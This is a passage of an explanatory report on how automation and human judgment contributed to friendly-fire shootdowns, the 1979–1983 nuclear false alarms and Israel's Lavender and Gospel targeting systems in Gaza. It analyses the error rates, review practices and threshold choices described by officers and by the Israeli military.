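The U.S. Navy published a summary of its findings in December 2025. In the passage that Janes quotes, the Navy said that the cruiser and the rest of the strike group had trained together too little, and it also blamed weak cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up and persisting when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner spoke up once, but no procedure required anyone to answer him.

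*U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that officials called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat. The Navy named causes in training, teamwork and equipment. It did not name a decision by Aegis to fire on its own, so the case is not an example of a machine choosing a target. Like the Vincennes's crew, the Gettysburg's had good reason to expect an attack, because Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023.

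### The Kuwaiti pilot

A pilot can make the same mistake without a warship's computers. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026), a single Kuwaiti pilot fired three missiles at the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar showed jets approaching.

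The shootdown happened in daylight, just after seven in the morning local time. A former pilot quoted in Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets* said the normal procedure is to check for a friendly IFF code and, if there is none, to identify the aircraft by eye. He thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It is not known whether the American jets' IFF was on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot tried to identify them by eye.

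The account of the pilot rests on unnamed sources, but the friendly fire is better established. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação Epic Fury*, reports that figures compiled by the US Congressional Research Service list all three jets as lost to friendly fire.

### Would more automation have prevented the shootdowns?

On the Vincennes, automating more of the information handling would probably have helped. If the IFF window had followed the airliner automatically, the supervisor would have been much less likely to pick up another aircraft's reply. An arrow on the large screens could have shown the whole room that the aircraft was climbing, and Crowe recommended that the Navy look into such a display. He also wanted an officer to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. Confirming the altitude on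 the console would have taken a few seconds.

If Aegis had been set to fire automatically, the result would have depended on its rules. Under the Vincennes's preset rule for fast, high-flying aircraft, it would not have fired at the airliner. But suppose a captain had turned the regional command's assumptions into a rule, and set Aegis to fire at any aircraft from Iran that kept approaching and ignored warnings. Flight 655 met all of those criteria, so Aegis might have destroyed it at 20 miles, where Rogers chose to wait.

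The crew were also slow with the manual steps. The officer handling the engagement pressed "engage" four times before selecting a weapon, despite repeated prompts to select one, while a colleague asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles. A more automatic system would have allowed a faster launch, but it would not have given anyone a better reason to hold fire.

The case for automation is even weaker for the Gettysburg. Software that classified the jets would have needed the same IFF and Link 16 data that the crew lacked. It could have warned the crew that the data were unreliable, but the strike group had known about the faults for weeks. Repairing the equipment and practising together would have addressed the causes the Navy identified. Automatic fire might have made things worse, since the crew stopped short of firing at the third aircraft.

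In Kuwait, a lock that stopped a pilot from firing at any aircraft with a valid friendly reply might have saved all three jets, but only if the F-15Es were transmitting and the Kuwaiti fighter could read their codes. Because the lock can only prevent a launch, a false reading could block a shot at an enemy but could not cause one at a friendly aircraft. A blocked shot could still be serious if an enemy had learned to imitate the code.

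## False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems

An early-warning system does similar work to the identification software in Patriot or Aegis but has no missiles of its own. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, computers combine the readings, and officers tell their superiors whether a nuclear attack is under way. A false warning could lead to millions of deaths, though more people have to accept it before anyone launches a weapon than have to accept a label on a Patriot screen. Two American false alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, are well documented in declassified papers and official inquiries. A Soviet alarm in September 1983 is more famous but less well documented.

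### The American warning system

A Soviet missile launched from land would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have arrived much sooner. In October 1979 the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute.

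Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June 1980 alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains how the system checked a warning. Satellites first detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars later picked up the missile itself. A natural event that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar too, so each could independently check the other.

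Four command posts assessed the data. The main one, inside a mountain in Colorado, belonged to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command. The others were at the Pentagon, at the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. All four received data directly from the satellites and the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts.

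When something suspicious appeared, officers at the four posts held a conference by phone. They could raise it to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders, and then to a missile attack conference with the president, which nobody had ever called. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to assess possible threats to North America. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right so far, but would miss a real attack if one came.

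### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD was testing software on the computers that ran the live warning system, and simulated attack data from the test crossed into the live display. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives the familiar explanation that someone had inserted a training tape by mistake. But four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, according to a letter described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

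Officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither source showed an attack. The test data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes after it first appeared, NORAD declared that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, puts the delay at six minutes.

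By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war had left without him. Missile crews had gone on the highest alert, and bomber crews had boarded their planes. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. But SAC and the Pentagon had received the same data at the same time as NORAD, so forces began to move before NORAD had finished checking.

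Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Before the centre opened, test data entered the live system as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to a memo in the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* records. Staff recognised the first error immediately.

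### The chip that changed zeros to twos

The false alarms of June 1980 began with a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to show that the communications line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because the fault affected only outgoing messages, which NORAD did not display.

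*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents that are not always consistent. Times are Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
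| 02:29 | SAC's screen has cleared, and crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
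| 02:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Within minutes, officers at all four posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. But SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, because bombers on the ground might have had only a few minutes to escape. He formally had authority over the order, but in practice the display determined whether the engines started. Hart and Goldwater called the order prudent, and it was easy to reverse.

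The Pentagon's decision to raise the level of the conference is harder to defend. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", because everyone was already convinced the data were false. The higher-level conference came with its own precautions, so an aircraft took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false.

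Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running the system in the same configuration, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. The three main commands had kept a phone line open since the first alarm, but SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD ruled out an attack after three and a half minutes, while SAC kept its alert going for 17. Podvig argues that officers who knew the system was producing errors should have hesitated before sounding the alarm again. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that the president's command aircraft did not move this time.

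The faulty chip does not explain everything. One screen showed 9,000 missiles during a six-second glitch on 28 May, and another showed 6 on 6 June, but neither number contains a two. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that engineers could not make the chip fail again in tests. The main repairs did not depend on the diagnosis. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added software to compare each outgoing message with the data it was based on. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's display with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

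Investigators disagreed about how serious the danger had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war. In 1985, GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and found that false events were continuing. Both judgments may be right, because a premature reaction, such as starting a bomber's engines, can still fall far short of an order to attack.

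Robert Gates, later defence secretary, gave a second-hand account of one of these alarms. He wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came at about the right hour and 2,200 is the kind of number the chip would have produced, whereas the screens in November showed 1,400.

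### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from a satellite system. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had joined the warning system only that year, were supposed to extend that to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

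Sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a US missile base in Montana may have caused the alarm, though those who proposed this explanation call it a guess. The satellite viewed the base at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle.

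Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the alarm. He expected a real American attack to be massive and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the satellite system. Soviet radars showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

The lack of radar detections was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. The radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, about halfway through its flight, so they would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. An independent check would have taken about a quarter of an hour, and Petrov had to give his opinion sooner, so he relied on whether the report was plausible. Judging plausibility would have been little help at NORAD in 1979, because the test data there simulated the kind of massive attack that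 officers expected. It could also lead an officer to dismiss a small but real attack.

A semi-official Russian history also mentions an alarm that year, though it gives the month as July, so Petrov is not the only source for the alarm itself. His reasoning, the pressure on him and his treatment by his superiors are known mainly from his own later accounts. He believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment rushed into service. The incident was secret until the early 1990s, and a 2022 article by Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, still relies on a 1999 Washington Post report.

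Accounts differ about what Petrov did. In the popular version, he kept the warning from his superiors. But Forden and colleagues think the satellite system may have sent it to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered officers there calling him for information. If so, his contribution was to tell them the warning was false. Forden and colleagues report no movement of Soviet forces.

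Petrov could not launch anything, and several higher headquarters would have assessed the warning before it reached the political leadership. Soviet plans at the time also appear to have called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory before retaliating. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but it is uncertain whether a different one would have led to war.

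### Near misses as evidence

Hart and Goldwater thought the alarms of June 1980 showed that the system as a whole worked, because people caught the computer's error. One could just as easily conclude that everyone was lucky. The historical record cannot settle the question, because every alarm in it ended without a war. If leaders had retaliated against a false alarm, there might be no records of it and no one to study them.

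Suppose there have been ten equally serious alarms, each with a probability *p* of causing a war. The chance of getting through all ten is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

If each false alarm independently has a probability *p* of starting a war, the chance that ten all end peacefully is 90 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, 74 per cent if it is 3 per cent, and 11 per cent if it is 20 per cent. Ten peaceful endings are therefore some evidence against a risk of 20 per cent, but they barely help distinguish 1 per cent from 3 per cent. Even this may overstate what they show, because if a war would have killed everyone who could study the record, anyone studying it would find that all ten alarms had ended peacefully, whatever the risk was. This objection is weaker, but still applies, if some historians would have survived.

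The number of alarms is uncertain too. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by computer faults, and its spokesmen could only say that they might happen two or three times a year. The glitch of 28 May 1980 did not become public for more than three decades. Patriot's record in Iraq allows a rough estimate of its error rate, but no one can make such an estimate for nuclear warning, because no false alarm has led to a nuclear launch and nobody has a full count of the occasions when one might have.

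Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited in the Archive's 2012 account, points out that the false alarms could have coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading towards the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers checking the sensors would have found real missiles in the air.

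One side's precautions could also look to the other like preparations for an attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". In June 1980, when reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

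### Human control and AI in warning systems

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A month later, the US National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

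These commitments matter most for systems like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would send firing orders to the remaining missiles. Removing those officers would leave a machine in control of the launch.

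People had complete control over launches during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so a ban on machine launch would not have applied to any of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) argues that such a ban leaves the less obvious risks untouched. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI targeting project, Maven, found no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worries more about sensors, intelligence software and language models outside those systems, whose errors could shape a leader's picture of a crisis without the leader knowing that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

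In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover warning systems, but the paper does not mention AI. A draft of the US declaration on military AI contained almost the same language, according to Shanahan, but the final version left it out.

In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). The 2024 agreement would not have applied because nobody had delegated a launch decision to a machine.

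Better software could also prevent false alarms. Hart and Goldwater described constantly struggling to make satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without sending officers too many irrelevant signals. Software that recognised missile plumes more accurately would make this easier, and Shanahan lists better early warning among AI's possible benefits. Such software would have been most useful in 1983, when the problem was telling sunlight from a rocket motor. It might not have helped in 1979, because realistic test data should look like an attack to any program that analyses it. In June 1980 the error entered after the analysis, and comparing the outgoing message with the original data was enough to catch it.

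Even if warning software improved greatly, most alarms would still be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and officers assess 78 possible threats a year, as they did in 1979. About one alarm in 78,000 would be real. Software that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would raise this to about one in 7,800. Officers would benefit from having fewer alarms to assess, but they might find the remaining ones more convincing than they should.

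AI could also weaken the check that worked in both American cases, when officers recognised the alarms as false by comparing NORAD's display with what the sensors showed. If one program combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, officers might have nothing to compare it with. Podvig adds that calling NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion. One safeguard would be to keep the separate sensor displays at every command post and have officers check them before acting on the program's assessment.

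## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostage. In the war that followed, the Israeli military used software to find bombing targets in Gaza, both people and buildings, faster than analysts could by hand. It mostly set its own pace, unlike officers assessing a missile warning, who have to decide before the missile arrives.

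Most accounts of the bombing mention three tools, none of which fires a weapon. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings as targets, Lavender suggests people, and Where's Daddy? reports when a person has arrived home.

Much of the public information about these systems comes from +972 Magazine, which Israelis and Palestinians run together, and its partner Local Call. Their investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All spoke anonymously. The military confirms that the Gospel and Lavender exist, but contradicts the officers about what Lavender does and how carefully analysts checked its output.

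### The Gospel

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects that may have links to an armed group. An analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target. RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source information and records of people's movements among the data the targeting directorate collects.

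Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said on the record that in the May 2021 operation in Gaza "the machine produced 100 targets in one day", whereas the army had at times in the past created 50 a year. If the daily rate continued for a year, it would be a 730-fold increase, but *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that the increase is in targets produced, not in strikes or authorisations to kill.

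The rate of strikes also grew, though by much less. The military attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days in 2021, or about 136 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, it attacked 15,000, or about 429 a day. Intelligence sources told +972 that in earlier operations, when the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day, it ran out of targets with military value.

The same investigation quotes a source from the targeting directorate who said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Other unnamed sources said the Gospel recommended the homes of suspected fighters, and that each file stated how many civilians an attack on the home would probably kill. The military said in November 2023 that the Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace" by improving the intelligence, and that the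 strikes caused minimal harm to civilians.

### Lavender

According to the officers, Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learns what known members have in common, then looks for the same characteristics in everyone else.

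Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who published a paper on Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, told the German news site netzpolitik.org that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026). In this method, a program receives examples of known members but no confirmed list of non-members, so it has to learn what an ordinary resident looks like from a population that still contains unidentified fighters.

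The characteristics that Lavender uses are not fully known. Articles often mention being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. These examples come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, who described how to build such a machine but did not name Lavender. If Lavender uses these characteristics, they would be less reliable in war, because people who flee bombing also change addresses and borrow phones.

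One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the program would have learned to treat the communication habits of rescue workers as a sign of Hamas membership, and given higher ratings to civilians with similar habits.

A rating has no effect until someone sets the threshold for treating a person as a target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." +972 obtained footage of the lecture, so the evidence that people set the threshold does not depend on anonymous officers, though the system he described was used in 2021. One of those officers, "B.", said that when there were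 too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. He said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number changed constantly with the threshold.

According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people it had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior members, the officers said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. They usually checked this by listening to the target's voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day.

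### Following people home

Officers said surveillance systems linked people on the list to their family homes. They said Where's Daddy? and similar programs tracked thousands of these people and alerted a targeting officer when one was at home. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) also describes Where's Daddy? as a tool that purportedly determines when a target is in a particular place.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The tracking program would then follow the phone to its new owner's home, and the voice check would confirm that the user was a man but not that he was the target.

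In a later Washington Post investigation, soldiers said the military obtained live pictures of people in their homes and used face recognition to compare them with its records of suspected Hamas members, according to TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*. This check could show that someone other than the suspect had the phone, but not that a man's high rating was wrong, because it relied on the same database.

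The soldiers also described a program that helped decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted active phones in the area and approved the bombing if the count suggested that less than 25 per cent of the population remained. They said it missed children without phones and people whose phones were switched off or had a poor signal. For example, if 400 of an area's 1,000 residents remain and 60 per cent of them have a working phone within range, the program counts 240 phones, equal to 24 per cent of the population, and approves the bombing.

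UN figures cited by +972 give some independent support for the claim that the military bombed many families at home. They show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. They do not show which of these families lived with someone on Lavender's list.

### The military's account

In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the military could attack. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF said that an analyst may not rely solely on a person's presence in the database, and that an operational commander decides on each strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also says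 the tools reduce errors, but in neither statement does it give an error rate for analysts with or without them.

The military and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts membership, but both may be partly right about human review, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible for this reason. It argues that Lavender and the Gospel could have been a reasonable way to start an investigation if enough analysts had then studied each person and place. The military's rules required this, but the officers said nobody did it for junior suspects.

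The officers also disagreed about the timing. One, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that officers entered tens of thousands of names into the tracking systems a few weeks after that. The difference matters because no one can tell from the number of people on the list how many of them the military attacked.

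Later reporting has added testimony without settling these disputes. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, but such a review could take 20 seconds or several hours. The 2026 documentary *Naza* presents further accounts from soldiers, but one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the two +972 investigations, so the film is not entirely independent of them.

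Woodcock and Rehak argue that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. IEMed (2025), a yearbook article on the military's use of AI, says critics have objected to a high tolerance for model errors and a lack of assessments after strikes. Such assessments could have revealed how often Lavender was wrong. But according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a later +972 article reported that the military automatically recorded as a terrorist anyone it killed after an algorithm had marked them. This account is second-hand, and TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel. If the claim is true, the military's own records would not show Lavender's mistakes.

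### What an error rate of 10 per cent means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

A 20-second review of everyone on the list would take

37,000 × 20 = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

At 20 seconds each, ten officers working eight hours a day could check 37,000 people in under three days. Half an hour for each person would take 18,500 hours, which is less than 12 days' work for 200 analysts. Kochavi said that the targeting directorate had hundreds of officers and soldiers. The army could not have investigated 37,000 people as thoroughly as it had once investigated a few dozen senior commanders, but it could probably have spent far more than 20 seconds on each. Half an hour would have allowed an analyst to look at the raw intelligence and check, for example, whether the man worked for the civil defence.

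The figure of 3,700 is much less certain than it looks. If staff checked 300 people and found 10 per cent to be wrong, sampling error alone means the true rate for the list they sampled was probably between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. A bigger problem is what the staff counted as correct. They checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which could include people who were not fighters. If they did not also check who was using each phone, their figure leaves out what B. described as the most common mistake.

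The rate also applied to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. At a lower threshold, Lavender would have marked more people, and probably a larger share of them wrongly. Sources told +972 in 2023 that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. Even if Lavender had found every member, a list of 37,000 would have included at least 7,000 people who did not belong to Hamas, limiting its precision to 81 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that the 90 per cent figure held for the longest version of the list, though it does not disprove the figure, because the membership estimate was approximate and some of those 7,000 may have belonged to Islamic Jihad.

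### Rare fighters and the choice of a threshold

The 10 per cent figure is the share of marked people whom Lavender got wrong, not the share of civilians whom it wrongly marked. The two can differ widely when fighters are rare, as in the hypothetical town of 100,000 people. For an invented example on Gaza's scale, suppose that 30,000 of its 2.2 million people are fighters. A program catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else:

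- fighters flagged: 30,000 × 0.90 = 27,000
- others flagged: 2,170,000 × 0.01 = 21,700
- precision: 27,000 ÷ 48,700 = 55 per cent

If the program correctly flagged 27,000 fighters, it could wrongly flag at most 3,000 civilians, or about one in 720, and still reach a precision of 90 per cent.

Checking the target's sex has some value. If half of the 21,700 wrongly flagged civilians were women, removing the women would raise precision from 55 to 71 per cent, but the other 10,850, all men, would still be wrongly flagged.

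Continuing the example, the person who sets the threshold might have these choices:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 2,170 | 89% |
| Medium | 27,000 | 21,700 | 55% |
| Low | 28,500 | 65,100 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 9,000 fighters and 19,530 other people, so only about a third of the added names are fighters, a smaller share than on the whole list. If the army lowered Lavender's threshold when it ran short of targets, as B. said, officers would have learned little about the people they were adding from a sample taken at the higher threshold. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

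The software cannot determine the right threshold, because the choice depends on how many civilians a commander is willing to put at risk to find one more fighter, and on what happens to the people above the threshold. A threshold that is reasonable for choosing whom an analyst should investigate may be far too low for choosing whom to bomb. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* calls setting the threshold arguably the point where human involvement matters most, and warns that a low threshold could make a bombing campaign effectively indiscriminate.

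### What commanders decided

The officers' accounts divide the work roughly as follows:

| Matter | Reported role of the software | Reported decision by people |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Rated residents | Chose the training examples and the threshold |
| Review | Supplied the names | Checked a sample, then mostly only the target's sex |
| Place of attack | Signalled that a person was at home | Chose to bomb homes, usually at night |
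| Civilian deaths | Estimated how many people were in the home | Allowed up to 15 or 20 for a junior suspect |
| Weapon | None reported | Chose unguided bombs for junior suspects |

The military disputes much of the right-hand column. It says that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike and do not apply fixed numbers to categories of people. It denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also says that unguided bombs are standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely, and that most of its munitions are guided.

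The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking members. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. For some senior commanders, it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths.

B. said that the limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior suspect fell from 15 to five after the first week of the war, and that officers then struggled to carry out attacks because a full household usually exceeded it. Commanders later raised the limit again. The software's estimates of who was at home could also be wrong, but an officer who expected a strike to kill ten civilians could proceed when the limit was 15 and not when it was five.

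### Did policy or automation cause the deaths?

In *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up by +972, several experts blame the deaths mainly on human decisions. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch accepts that the technology is problematic but points out that people decided how to use it.

One of the officers gave the example of a home with one Hamas member and ten civilians, which shows how much those decisions mattered. Suppose the military bombs ten such homes and kills everyone inside. If the software is right every time, the strikes kill ten fighters and 100 civilians. If it is wrong once, they kill nine fighters and 101 civilians. Catching the mistake beforehand would save 11 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all ten strikes and save all 101, though the nine fighters would also survive. In this example, the decision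 to bomb homes accounts for most of the civilian deaths, although a 10 per cent error is terrible for the family wrongly attacked.

The timing also supports the policy explanation. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Unnamed sources told +972 that the military attacked such buildings to shock civilians and thereby pressure Hamas, while the military said that all the buildings contained legitimate military targets. By the end of the second week, the bombing had killed about 1,900 children and 1,000 women. The army was only then approving the automatic use of Lavender's lists, although the Gospel was already available.

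However, the army arguably could not have carried out the policy of attacking every Hamas member at home without the software. Before the war, officers had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior member of Hamas, find his address and work out when he was there. They could do that for a few dozen people, but B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

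The commander of Unit 8200 had complained in his book that people were a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. That bottleneck also limited the killing, because officers who could investigate only a few people had to choose the most important ones. One source said an officer could add about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed. Another, "C.", said that when an attack fell through, officers moved straight to the next target because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

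Policy best explains why an attack on one junior suspect could kill his whole family, while software best explains how the army could find so many suspects to attack. An expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's report on the Washington Post investigation also attributes the higher death toll to both a looser limit on civilian deaths and faster, possibly inaccurate software. If the officers are right, the software also made it easier to keep the policy going. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier."

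B. had a point about grief, since angry and exhausted people make bad judgments, and a program would at least apply the same criteria to everyone. But people in the same army set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths during those same weeks. Lavender could not correct their decisions, and it applied them to far more people than the officers could have investigated themselves.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the software. Lebanon24 (2026) summarises an opinion article from Israel National News in which Amy Neustein defends Lavender. She argues that Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held hostages and foreign governments wanted a shorter war, and that relying on human checks alone might have led it to use less precise methods. This is plausible, because the bombing of high-rises in the first days suggests that a shortage of named suspects would not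 have stopped the bombing. But she compares Lavender only with cruder bombing. The army could also have kept the software and used a higher threshold, a longer review and a lower limit on civilian deaths. It would then have attacked fewer people, but B. says his superiors wanted the opposite and "really shouted at us."

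## The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran

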